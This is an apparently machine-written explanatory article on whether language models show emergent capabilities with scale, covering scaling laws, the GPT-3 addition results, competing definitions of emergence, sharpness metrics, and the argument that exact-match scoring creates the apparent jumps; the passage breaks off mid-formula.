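# Emergent capabilities in language models: whether they exist and how benchmarks can detect them

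## Language models, scale and the abilities reported to appear suddenly

Emergent capabilities are abilities that small language models appear to lack but larger models of the same design have. The best-known example is three-digit addition, which researchers tested in 2020 on eight models of increasing size. The smaller models got almost no answers right, while the largest got four in five, and most of the improvement came between the two largest models. Researchers have since listed more than a hundred such cases, but they disagree about whether these reflect abrupt changes in what models can do or a side effect of how tests score answers.

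### What a language model predicts

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In GPT-3, a model family that OpenAI described in 2020, a token averages about 0.7 words. After the words "The capital of France is", a good model gives a high probability to "Paris" and a low one to nearly everything else in its vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens. To produce text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. It answers a question the same way, by continuing the text with an answer.

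The probabilities come out of a long chain of arithmetic, and the adjustable numbers in that chain are the model's parameters, or weights. The largest GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. In pretraining, the developer starts from random values and runs a huge body of text through the model. After each batch an algorithm nudges the parameters so that the tokens that really came next would have had a higher probability. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A token that got a probability of one half costs 0.69, and one that got a hundredth costs 4.6. The average over a text of $T$ tokens is the cross-entropy loss:

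$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Pretraining loss is this average on general text, usually text that the developer held back from training. Lower is better.

Scale means the size of the training run. Researchers measure it by the number of parameters, training tokens, or arithmetic operations (FLOPs), also called training compute. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates training compute at about six operations per parameter per training token. The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion operations, or roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$.

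### What a scaling law forecasts

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell along a remarkably regular curve. As long as training data did not run short, a model with $N$ parameters had a loss of about

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

where $N_c$ is a constant that they fitted to the results. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by about 0.84. They found similar curves for the amount of data and for compute. A formula of this kind is a scaling law. With logarithmic scales on both axes it plots as a straight line, so a developer can train a few small models, extend the line, and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying for it.

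Text is never fully predictable, so loss cannot fall to zero, and a common version of the law adds a floor $L_\infty$:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + aC^{-\alpha}$$

Here $C$ can be compute, parameters or data, and $a$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the slope can differ between experimental regimes, so the law is a local empirical fit rather than a universal theorem. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) points out that there is also no settled explanation for why loss should follow a power law.

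Even a perfect forecast of loss is not enough to predict how a model will do on a particular task. Loss is an average over every token in a mixed body of text, and few of those tokens are answers to arithmetic problems. A 5% drop could come from better spelling, better recall of names or better arithmetic. Lower loss tends to go with better scores across many tasks taken together, but a single task can depart from the trend. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the temperature on a given day.

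### Benchmarks, metrics and prompts

Researchers test what a model can do on a particular task with a benchmark, a set of test items with a procedure for running and scoring them. The metric is the rule that turns the model's outputs into a score. Exact match, one of the strictest metrics, gives full credit if the output is identical to the reference answer and none otherwise. If the reference answer is 1053, an output of 1052 gets no credit, the same as an unrelated word.

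Chance level is the score that blind guessing would earn. It is 25% on questions with four answer options and 50% on yes-or-no questions. For adding two three-digit numbers it is practically zero, because the answer can be anything up to 1998. A model with no ability can therefore score 50% on one benchmark and 0% on another.

The text that a tester feeds to the model is the prompt. Models fresh from pretraining continue text and often do not follow instructions well, so testers commonly show them the pattern first. Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples ahead of the question. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024), a study of how a small Google model adds, has this prompt:

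```
15 + 85 = 100
65 + 12 = 77
43 + 90 =
```

A model that continues with 133 has answered correctly. The first two lines affect its answer only while they are in the prompt. In-context learning means that a model does better at a task by using information in the prompt or the session, with no change to its weights. Few-shot prompting is one way to test for it.

Adding solved examples to the prompt can greatly improve accuracy. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that the largest GPT-3 model got 34% of three-digit additions right when given only the question, 65.5% with one solved example and 80% with fifty. They left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one it had already learned in pretraining. For addition, recognition seems much likelier, because the model got a third of the answers right with no examples.

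### The reports that began the dispute

The addition result comes from the same GPT-3 experiments. Brown and colleagues wrote 2,000 addition questions using random pairs of whole numbers below 1,000, and gave them to all eight models with fifty solved examples in the prompt. They counted an answer as correct only if the sum was exactly right.

| Parameters | Correct answers out of 2,000 | Share correct |
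|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 3 | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 9 | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 6 | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 11 | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 15 | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 18 | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 168 | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 1,608 | 80.4% |

Memorised answers do not explain the top score. A search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 problems, and the model sometimes failed to carry a one, which suggests that it was calculating the answers.

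Two years later Ganguli and colleagues made these figures a leading example of what they called abrupt specific capability scaling. Accuracy was under 1% for every model below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion, and they described the graph as a hockey stick. But the graph has few points. OpenAI tested nothing between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a thirteenfold gap, so the data cannot show whether accuracy jumped at some particular size or climbed across the whole interval. The number of correct answers also rose from 3 to 18 over the first six models, an increase too small to see on an axis that runs to 100%.

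They gave two further examples. One was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects from law to mathematics and on which guessing earns 25%. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher model scored under 30% at every size below 6 billion parameters, and the full model of 280 billion scored 60%. The other was writing short computer programs. The share of programs that solved the problem rose from 6% to 13% when a Google model doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after very little improvement over the previous hundredfold increase in size. The scores are lower, but the two model sizes are much closer together, and in that respect this is better evidence of a fast rise than the addition curve.

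*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) popularized the word "emergent". It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concludes that such an ability could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), describes this definition as the most used in the academic literature. When performance is plotted against scale, scores stay near chance up to some threshold and then rise well above chance.

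Wei and colleagues gathered results from several model families and noted the scale at which each ability first appeared. They relied mainly on training compute, since a parameter count can mislead. DeepMind's Chinchilla, for instance, has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but took about as much compute, because it trained on far more text. Four of their entries give an idea of the range:

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) |
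|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Maths word problems, with worked steps in the prompt | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average over 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The threshold is the scale at which a model's score first rises above the floor, and the model may still be far from competent. Addition is listed at 13 billion parameters, although GPT-3 still got more than nine in ten sums wrong at that size. The second entry is chain-of-thought prompting, a technique in which the solved examples in the prompt show their intermediate steps. Below the listed scale, it did no better than ordinary prompting.

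Word in Context has the most instructive history of the four. Each item gives two sentences that share a word and asks whether the word has the same meaning in both. For example, an outfitter equips a safari in one sentence and sells a man boots in the other, so the expected answer is no. Guessing earns 50%, and GPT-3 did no better with one solved example. With more examples it reached about 55% on the development questions, but it fell back to chance on the official test set. Brown and colleagues suspected that the problem was GPT-3's design, which processes text only from left to right, and thought a model that used context in both directions might do better. Chinchilla, at around 5 × 10²³ operations, also failed. Then Google's PaLM, another left-to-right model, scored above chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴. The suspicion about design had been reasonable, but GPT-3's failure did not mean that this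 kind of model could not do the task.

Wei and colleagues noted that the thresholds are not fixed. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 and LaMDA did not, although both were larger and had used more compute. Better training data may be the reason. The training method also matters. After extra training on writing out intermediate steps, models with as few as 40 million parameters began to benefit on eight-digit addition.

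*137 emergent abilities of large language models*, by Wei, lists 67 BIG-Bench tasks and 51 MMLU subjects, and the rest are individual results and prompting techniques. The total is less impressive than it sounds, because each MMLU subject counts as a separate ability. The 67 BIG-Bench tasks are about a third of that collection. On others, scores improved smoothly or no model beat chance. Two of the researchers sorted the curves by hand, and they acknowledged that "near-random" leaves room for judgement.

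Wei and colleagues also reported a result that is hard to reconcile with the idea that small models simply lack these abilities. For six of the BIG-Bench tasks, they computed the cross-entropy loss on the correct answers alongside the usual scores. On all six, loss kept improving among LaMDA models trained with fewer than about 10²² operations, while accuracy stayed flat. For example, if one model gives the right answer a probability of one in a million and a larger one gives it one in a thousand, both will almost always output something else and score zero, but the loss halves from 13.8 to 6.9.

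"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" acknowledged that all-or-nothing scoring could make gradual progress look like a jump, an objection that critics later developed in full. It did not accept this as a complete explanation, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right, and on three tasks rescored with metrics that give partial credit. The improving loss also could not be used to predict where accuracy would begin to rise.

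All of these models date from 2022 or earlier, and later ones are far more capable, but the dispute they started is still about two questions. The first is whether the jumps reflect an abrupt change in the model as scale increases, or steady growth in ability that crosses a threshold set by the scoring rule. The second is what kind of test could distinguish the two, since pass-or-fail scores on a handful of model sizes would look much the same in either case.

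## What it means to call an ability emergent

Some of this disagreement arises because researchers mean different things by "emergent", so two of them can reach opposite verdicts on the same accuracy curve. The philosopher George Henry Lewes used the term in the 1870s, and the physicist Philip Anderson popularised the idea in a 1972 essay, "More Is Different". He argued that large collections of particles have properties that nobody could find by extrapolating from a few of them. In research on language models, the word has at least five meanings.

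### Five senses of the word

A definition has to start from something measurable. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats an ability as an expected score:

$$A_s = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,m(M_s, x, y)\,]$$

Here $M_s$ is the model at scale $s$, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that the test questions $x$ and reference answers $y$ come from, and $m$ is the metric. A different set of questions or a different metric gives a different $A_s$, so "GPT-3 can add" is strictly a claim about a particular test. An ability can then be emergent in the sense that it is:

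- **Absent in smaller models and present in larger ones.** $A_s$ is at chance level for the smaller models and clearly above it for the larger ones.
- **Sharp.** $A_s$ rises from chance to well above chance over a small increase in scale.
- **Unpredictable.** A stated forecasting method, applied to smaller models, could not have given the scale at which $A_s$ would rise.
- **Not explicitly trained for.** The developer neither made the ability a training target nor supplied examples in order to teach it.
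- **Emergent in the complexity-science sense.** The network has a new internal organisation, and a description with far fewer variables than the network has weights is enough to predict its behaviour.

Wei and colleagues define an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and its appearance in larger models is unpredictable. The curve they describe is typically sharp. The best-known critique, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), takes sharpness and unpredictability as the two defining properties and disputes both. Even if the critique is right, a model could still have an ability that nobody trained it for.

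Physicists usually compare a whole with its parts. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, takes novelty as the defining feature, meaning that a whole has a property its parts lack, as when a piece of gold is shiny but a gold atom is not. He also reviews other features associated with emergence, including discontinuity and unpredictability, and concludes that nobody has established whether they are necessary or sufficient for novelty. The comparison does not carry over neatly to language models, because a model with 125 million parameters is a smaller whole, not a part of one with 175 billion. McKenzie suggests comparing the system with a random configuration of itself instead, which is close to what researchers do when they test whether a model beats guessing.

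### How the senses come apart

An ability can appear abruptly as models scale and still be easy to predict. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the example of an underlying score that grows steadily with the logarithm of scale, on a benchmark that records only whether the score reaches a pass mark. Suppose the score rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in training compute, and the pass mark is 50. Models trained with $10^{21}$, $10^{22}$ and $10^{23}$ operations score 20, 30 and 40 and fail, while the model at $10^{24}$ scores 50 and passes. Someone with the first three scores could have predicted the scale at which models would pass, but three recorded fails would have given them no trend to extrapolate.

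A claim that an ability is unpredictable therefore has to name the prediction method. Wei and colleagues considered one method, extrapolating from the performance of smaller models, and another might have worked where that one failed. But the computer scientist Tianshi Li pointed out in Quanta Magazine that the critics, Schaeffer and colleagues, do not explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, and that in this sense the abilities remain unpredictable. That seems right, since a jump is much easier to explain afterwards than to forecast.

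The opposite combination, an ability that improves gradually without dedicated training, is common. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) tracked models on 12 tasks that improve steadily and 6 that improve suddenly, with two solved examples in each prompt. It plotted accuracy against perplexity ($e$ raised to the power of the loss) on held-out text. On the steady tasks, accuracy rose gradually as perplexity fell. On the other six, it rose sharply once perplexity dropped below about 8, a loss of about 2.1. The models learned both kinds of task through general next-token prediction, so the absence of dedicated training does not make an ability appear suddenly.

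According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) wrote of "gradual emergent abilities" after analysing two snapshots of a public leaderboard, one with 1,186 models and the other with 4,569. Sun and Wang found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. Their phrase would be a contradiction if emergence were sharp by definition. Their result is weaker evidence against jumps than one might expect from so many models, because models with different training data may cross a threshold at different sizes, and pooling them would smooth the curve.

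Read literally, "not explicitly trained for" covers every ability except predicting the next token, even spelling, because that prediction is the only explicit target of pretraining. A more useful criterion is whether the training data contained material that teaches the task. This is hard to check, since developers rarely publish their data. The search of GPT-3's training text for the addition problems is the right kind of evidence, but it doesn't show how many other sums the model was trained on.

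### The complexity-science sense

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that researchers should reserve the word "emergent" for cases where a simpler description of the system becomes possible. This definition does not require an abrupt change. In their fluid example, a physicist could in principle track the position and momentum of every molecule in a river, but fluid dynamics predicts the flow from a few bulk quantities such as mass and pressure. In their terms, the bulk description "screens off" the molecular details, which add almost nothing to the prediction once the bulk quantities are known.

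They list five conditions and suggest that "emergence" typically applies when at least some of them hold:

- Scaling: adding more generic components produces a new internal organisation that allows a simpler description.
- Criticality: the system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as water does when it freezes, and its new organisation allows a new description.
- Compression: the system forms compressed internal representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
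- Novel bases: it finds a small set of building blocks, a kind of internal alphabet, from which it can encode the regularities in its data.
- Generalisation: capabilities that arise from one task help with different tasks.

The published accuracy curves seem to fit the conditions on scaling and criticality, but both conditions also require a new internal organisation, which an accuracy curve cannot show.

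Krakauer and colleagues also separate two kinds of system. In a "knowledge-out" system, such as a gas or a crystal, complicated structure arises from many simple, nearly identical parts following simple rules. Quartz generates a voltage under pressure because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms bond, and nobody designed or selected it for that. In a "knowledge-in" system, such as a brain, an economy or a language model, the structure comes largely from a complicated environment that the system has adapted to. Training adjusts each weight of a language model individually, using an enormous amount of text that already contains facts, rules and worked arithmetic. When such a model can do something new, the obvious explanation is that the ability came from training.

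Emergence is still possible in a knowledge-in system. Birds are products of evolution, yet a flock can avoid obstacles as a unit because each bird keeps some distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays close to the group. To show that this behaviour is emergent, a biologist has to describe both the flock and the rules the birds follow. For a language model, a researcher has to describe both the ability and the mechanism inside the network.

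This is why they claim that an accuracy curve alone cannot settle whether an ability is emergent. A half-written computer program may do nothing useful until the programmer adds the last control loop, when its performance jumps from zero to perfect only because the program is now complete. They also question the comparison with phase transitions in physics, because temperature is a single number, whereas "scale" on the horizontal axis of a benchmark graph stands for billions of interacting weights, a huge body of text, or both.

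Krakauer and colleagues distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence, by which they mean the use of a few compact ideas to solve a wide range of problems. Their example is a calculator. It far exceeds people at arithmetic, but engineers built in its efficient methods, and it cannot draw an analogy between two of them or adapt one to a new purpose. In 2025 they judged that language models had at best shown emergent capability. On the addition problems given to GPT-3, a calculator, a giant table of memorised sums and a network that had learned to carry the one could all get the same score.

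Scale is not necessary for emergence in this sense either. Researchers trained a model, OthelloGPT, only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. They did not need to compare small and large models. Krakauer and colleagues consider this a possible case of emergence, with reservations. A later study concluded that the representation was closer to a large collection of rules of thumb than to a compact model, and Krakauer and colleagues think the evidence that the representation caused the network's correct predictions is weak.

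### Is the bar too high?

If OthelloGPT does not clearly meet the complexity-science standard, hardly any reported ability will. Berti and colleagues adopt this standard and turn it into three questions: whether a simple circuit (a set of components that jointly carry out a computation) tracks the ability, whether altering the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the circuit screens off the rest of the weights. They acknowledge that most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list remain untested in this way. For example, nobody has applied the standard to three-digit addition, so researchers cannot yet use it to determine whether that ability is emergent.

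The standard is demanding but usable, because researchers have found circuits for a few abilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* recounts how researchers identified the circuit that a small network uses for modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face. They could measure the circuit's components developing before accuracy on unseen problems jumped. Berti and colleagues point to a three-stage circuit for abstract symbol patterns, and researchers have done similar work on the induction heads behind some in-context learning.

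These examples show that the test is feasible, mostly for narrow tasks, but not that every ability has a simple circuit. Krakauer and colleagues quote researchers at Anthropic, who found that describing a model's mechanisms faithfully required an enormous causal graph even in fairly simple contexts. If that is typical, many abilities would fail the complexity-science test even if their scores rose abruptly.

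Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same complexity. He argues that neural networks' abilities are genuinely emergent because they arise from many simple units acting together and cannot be derived from what the individual units do. A network's ability to recognise cats, for instance, is spread across its weights rather than located in a single neuron. He thinks the debate about metrics misses the point. But his definition would make almost everything a network learns emergent, including what the smallest models can do, so it cannot help explain why some scores jump suddenly and others climb gradually.

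For most reported abilities, researchers can currently test only claims about scores: whether smaller models lack the ability, how sharply it appears, and whether anyone could have predicted it.

### Putting a number on sharpness

Judging sharpness by eye leaves room for argument, so the researchers who built BIG-Bench defined two measures, "linearity" and "breakthroughness". Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, use both. Take the scores $y_1, \dots, y_n$ of a family of models in order of increasing size, and let

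$$I = \operatorname{sign}\!\big(\arg\max_i y_i - \arg\min_i y_i\big)\,\big(\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i\big)$$

This is the gap between the best and worst scores, with a minus sign if the best score belongs to a smaller model than the worst. The two measures divide it by a typical step between neighbouring models:

$$\text{linearity} = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}_i\,(y_i-y_{i-1})^2}} \qquad\quad \text{breakthroughness} = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_i-y_{i-1})^2}}$$

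A single large jump greatly increases the mean but may barely affect the median, so a curve that is otherwise flat gets low linearity and high breakthroughness. Schaeffer and colleagues used the breakthroughness formula under the name "emergence score" in their analysis of BIG-Bench.

Berti and colleagues work through an example with four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The gap between the best and worst scores is 85 points. The steps between successive models are 5, 10 and 70 points. The squares of these steps are 25, 100 and 4,900, so the median square is 100, and its square root is 10. The emergence score is the gap divided by this root, or 85 / 10 = 8.5.

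They use this example to criticise a threshold of 100, which they attribute to Schaeffer and colleagues. Under that threshold, the gap between the best and worst results has to exceed 100 times the typical step, and a leap from 20% to 90% would not count. They suggest that scores between 20 and 100 might reasonably count as emergent too, but their own example scores below 20, and they give no statistical reason for starting there. It is also unclear how much Schaeffer and colleagues relied on a cut-off. The text of their paper does not state a threshold of 100, and it describes a high score as only suggesting emergence, which is why they also analysed Wei's hand-sorted list.

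A bigger problem is that no single threshold can work for every family of models. If scores rise in equal steps, the emergence score is simply the number of steps. A perfectly straight line through four models scores 3, and one through 101 models scores 100. Applying the formulas to a few series, including GPT-3's results on three-digit addition, shows how much depends on which models someone happened to test:

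| Series of scores | Emergence score | Linearity |
|---|---|---|
| Four models: 5%, 10%, 20%, 90% | 8.5 | 2.1 |
| Four models rising from 5% to 90% in equal steps | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-3 addition, eight models | 321 | 2.9 |
| The same, with three imaginary models added between the largest two | 15 | 6.9 |

GPT-3's addition curve scores 321, well above a threshold of 100. The last row adds three hypothetical models between 13 and 175 billion parameters, with accuracy rising evenly through 26%, 44% and 62%. The score falls to about 15, although the results for the original eight models are the same. The formula uses the order of the models but not how far apart they are in scale, so a wide gap between tested sizes can look like a sharp rise.

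The addition score also depends on very few correct answers. The median step between neighbouring GPT-3 models was 5 correct answers out of 2,000, about what luck could produce. On a test of 20 questions, the six smallest models could easily all have scored zero. The median step would then be zero and the emergence score infinite, so a less precise test can make an ability look more emergent.

Even a good test on models closely spaced in size can give different results from one set of training runs to the next. Zhao and colleagues trained small models of several sizes on a counting task using 250 seeds, the random starting points of training, while keeping the data and other settings the same. With one seed, scores rose almost in a straight line as the models grew, and with another they jumped. A high emergence score from a single run at each size may therefore reflect chance as well as the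 task.

### What each sense requires

| Sense | Evidence it needs | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Absent in smaller models, present in larger ones | Scores at chance in small models and above it in large ones, on a test long enough to detect rare successes | Wei and colleagues |
| Sharp | Scores from closely spaced model sizes, ideally with several seeds at each | Schaeffer and colleagues, as a claim to challenge |
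| Unpredictable | A stated forecasting method that used only smaller models and failed | Wei and colleagues; Schaeffer and colleagues, as a claim to challenge |
| Not explicitly trained for | Knowledge of the training targets and a search of the training data | Common in informal use, as Berti and colleagues note |
| Complexity-science | An internal mechanism that predicts the behaviour, and a change in behaviour when researchers alter it | Krakauer and colleagues; Berti and colleagues |

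## The argument that the jumps come from the metric

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?", by Schaeffer and colleagues, makes the fullest case that scoring rules create the jumps. It won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS 2023. Schaeffer and colleagues propose that a model's accuracy on each token improves gradually with scale, but that a metric that gives no partial credit turns this into a long flat stretch followed by a leap. Tests with too few questions then make the low scores in the flat stretch look like zero.

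### From falling loss to exact match

The argument assumes a scaling law in which the average loss per token, $\ell$, falls smoothly as the number of parameters $N$ grows, for instance as $(N/c)^{\alpha}$, where $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants and $\alpha$ is negative. Schaeffer and colleagues use a power law only as an illustration, and any smooth decline would work. Later summaries omit this qualification. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, presents as a finding that measures such as loss and token probability follow a smooth, predictable power law even where benchmark scores jump.

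The argument assumes that loss on the answers to a particular task falls smoothly with scale, but scaling laws describe loss on general text. The assumption seems sound for some tasks and doubtful for others. Wei and colleagues found that loss on the correct answers improved while accuracy stayed flat. But on the three tasks where the model had to write out an answer, the loss curve also had what they called an "elbow" at the scale where accuracy rose sharply. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a blog post that answers the critics, Wei notes that the loss curve for one of these tasks, transliteration into the International Phonetic Alphabet, has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. For the arithmetic task in the same comparison, he says loss is only slightly smoother than exact match.

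Because the loss on a token is $-\ln p$, the probability of the correct token is $p(N) = e^{-\ell(N)}$, which rises smoothly towards 1 as loss falls towards zero.

If each token in the answer is right with probability $p$, regardless of the others, then two tokens are both right with probability $p \times p$. All $L$ tokens, which exact match requires, are right with probability $p^L$:

$$\text{Accuracy}(N) \approx p(N)^L = \exp\!\left(-L\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right)$$

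For a five-token answer, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right ($p$) | Average number of wrong tokens, $5(1-p)$ | Exact-match accuracy, $p^5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

A rise in $p$ from 0.3 to 0.5 adds only three percentage points to exact match, which is barely visible on a graph. A rise of about the same size, from 0.8 to 0.99, adds 62 points. The contrast is greater for longer answers.

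### Are the token errors independent?

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that token errors are not independent, but argue that treating them as independent still reproduces the general shape of the published curves. The assumption matters more than this suggests, because one mistake often brings others. For example, a model that has not learned to carry will get several digits wrong in the same sum. In the extreme case, errors always occur together, and each answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong. A model with $p = 0.8$ would then get 80% of five-token answers right, instead of the 33% expected under independence. Exact match would rise as fast as per-token accuracy, so the metric would not explain any of the jump.

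The argument has a better defence than the one in the paper, and it does not assume that tokens are independent. When a model samples an answer token by token, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of each correct token given the correct tokens before it. The total loss on the answer therefore determines the chance of an exact match. This does not hold if the tester always takes the most likely token instead of sampling.

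But the formula still uses one value of $p$ for every question. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy, with $p = 0.99$, and half are hard, with $p = 0.3$. The model gets 48% of five-token answers right, but the formula gives 11% if we use the average $p$ of 0.645. When questions vary in difficulty, they become solvable at different scales, and the curve for the whole test tends to be gentler than the formula implies.

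One rough check is to use the formula to infer changes in the loss per token from GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition. If accuracy equals $p^L$, then $-\ln(\text{accuracy})$ is $L$ times the loss per token, so both change by the same percentage from one model to another, whatever the value of $L$. The implied loss falls by 5 or 6% with each doubling in size between 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters, and by almost half with each doubling from there to 175 billion. Under a single power law, the percentage would be the same throughout.

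Exact match exaggerates the jump in this curve, but correcting for it still leaves a marked bend. The calculation has weaknesses, because the smaller models may have got some of their few correct answers by luck, and the sums differ in difficulty. Still, the simplest version of the argument, which assumes one smooth power law and one value of $p$, does not fit the best-known example very well.

### When a small score looks like zero

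The last premise concerns resolution, the smallest success rate that a test can distinguish from zero. With $n$ questions, the smallest possible score above zero is $1/n$. A model with $p = 0.3$ gives a fully correct five-token answer about once in 410 attempts. It has a 78% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, but should get about five right on a test of 2,000. Some of the tests behind the reported jumps had fewer than 100 questions. One BIG-Bench task that Wei and colleagues analysed, on logical arguments, has 32.

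A short test can miss a small model's rare successes. This is a good reason to doubt that small models have no ability at all, but it cannot explain why larger models then improve so quickly. GPT-3's addition test had enough questions to record the small models' rare successes, and accuracy still rose sharply in the larger models.

Schaeffer and colleagues also attribute the jumps to gaps between the sizes of the larger models. Wei agrees that a model with 1,000,000 parameters is unlikely to guess at random while one with 1,000,001 scores 90%, and that with enough model sizes the curve might well be continuous. But he replies that a continuous curve can still be flat up to some size and then rise, and that extending the flat part would not show where the rise begins. He says OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute,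 whereas other scores are unpredictable even from a model trained with half the compute.

### GPT-3's arithmetic, scored another way

The first of the paper's three tests used the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered through its public interface in March 2023, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues asked them to multiply two-digit numbers and to add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Under exact-match scoring, the usual jump appeared when the answer had four or five digits.

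They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the minimum number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn an output into the correct answer. If errors are mostly replacements, the expected distance is about $L(1-p)$, which falls linearly as $p$ rises, without the sudden acceleration of $p^L$. Scored this way, performance improved gradually with model size.

When they generated more test questions, every model in the family scored above chance even under exact match, as they had also expected. As the target answer grew from one to five digits, exact-match accuracy fell roughly geometrically, as $p^L$ implies, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length. This is the strongest arithmetic result because it supports the specific formula, not just the general idea that progress is gradual. It is also the best evidence that dependence between tokens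 does not invalidate the approximation, at least on these tasks. As Berti and colleagues point out, though, the paper describes the match as qualitative and gives no error bounds or statistical test.

Both metrics scored the same outputs, so the difference between the curves must come from the scoring. But edit distance may not measure arithmetic ability. Berti and colleagues give the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. If each digit is a token, an answer of 2724 is only one edit from correct, although it is off by 7,000. An answer of 9699 is off by only 25 but needs three edits. A model could also improve its edit distance without getting better at addition, by learning to stop after the last digit instead of adding stray text.

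Schaeffer and colleagues could reply that they needed a metric that rises in step with per-token accuracy, and edit distance roughly does. This is a fair answer to the question of whether the outputs changed abruptly. But it does not show that the models' ability to add grew gradually, because the early gains may have come from formatting answers correctly or getting the easier digits right.

Schaeffer and colleagues plotted accuracy on a logarithmic vertical axis to make the small models' scores visible. On that axis, a rise from 0.1% to 1% takes up as much space as one from 10% to 100%. Berti and colleagues object that accuracy on some of the longer answers still went from under 10% to nearly 100% at the largest model, and that the new axis merely makes this look smooth. They are right that the jump in accuracy remains, but the log plot does show that the small models scored above zero.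 The original prediction was also only that accuracy would improve as smoothly as the $p^L$ formula allows, and that curve is steep on an ordinary axis.

Other critics had attributed the jumps to the horizontal axis, which is usually logarithmic in model size. Wei redrew the BIG-Bench arithmetic results with a linear axis and still found a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters. He also argues that the logarithmic axis fairly reflects how developers build models, since each PaLM model, for example, is roughly eight times the size of the one before.

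Four models, with a 26-fold gap in size between the largest two, are also too few to establish that a curve is smooth. The 13-billion-parameter model, where performance on addition first rose sharply in the original results, was not among them. Berti and colleagues also see irregularities in the edit-distance curves for several answer lengths.

### The BIG-Bench results

If the metric causes the jumps, they should cluster under particular metrics, whatever the task or model family. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on published BIG-Bench results, since they could not run most of the models themselves. Using the emergence score, they found possible jumps under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent tasks involved only four metrics, and exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Multiple-choice grade gives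 a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and nothing otherwise.

The 92% figure is less informative than it sounds. If nine in ten BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics, roughly nine in ten emergent tasks would use them even if the metric had no effect. A better test is whether jumps are more common under these metrics than their overall use would suggest. Some of the other 34 metrics are also poor comparisons because they are specialised measures, such as a score for gender stereotypes, that probably apply to very few tasks.

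Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, some combinations may show a jump by chance. They put the number of combinations at around a million, although their figures multiply to 88,000. The warning still holds, particularly for short, noisy tests.

Multiple-choice tasks need a separate explanation, because the answer is a single choice and there is no long string of tokens to get right. Here the culprit is the threshold. With two options, a model that gives the right one a probability of 0.49 scores zero, and one that gives it 0.51 scores full marks. The Brier score avoids this by measuring the squared error of the probability. For a question with two possible outcomes, it is

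$$\text{Brier} = (1-q)^2$$

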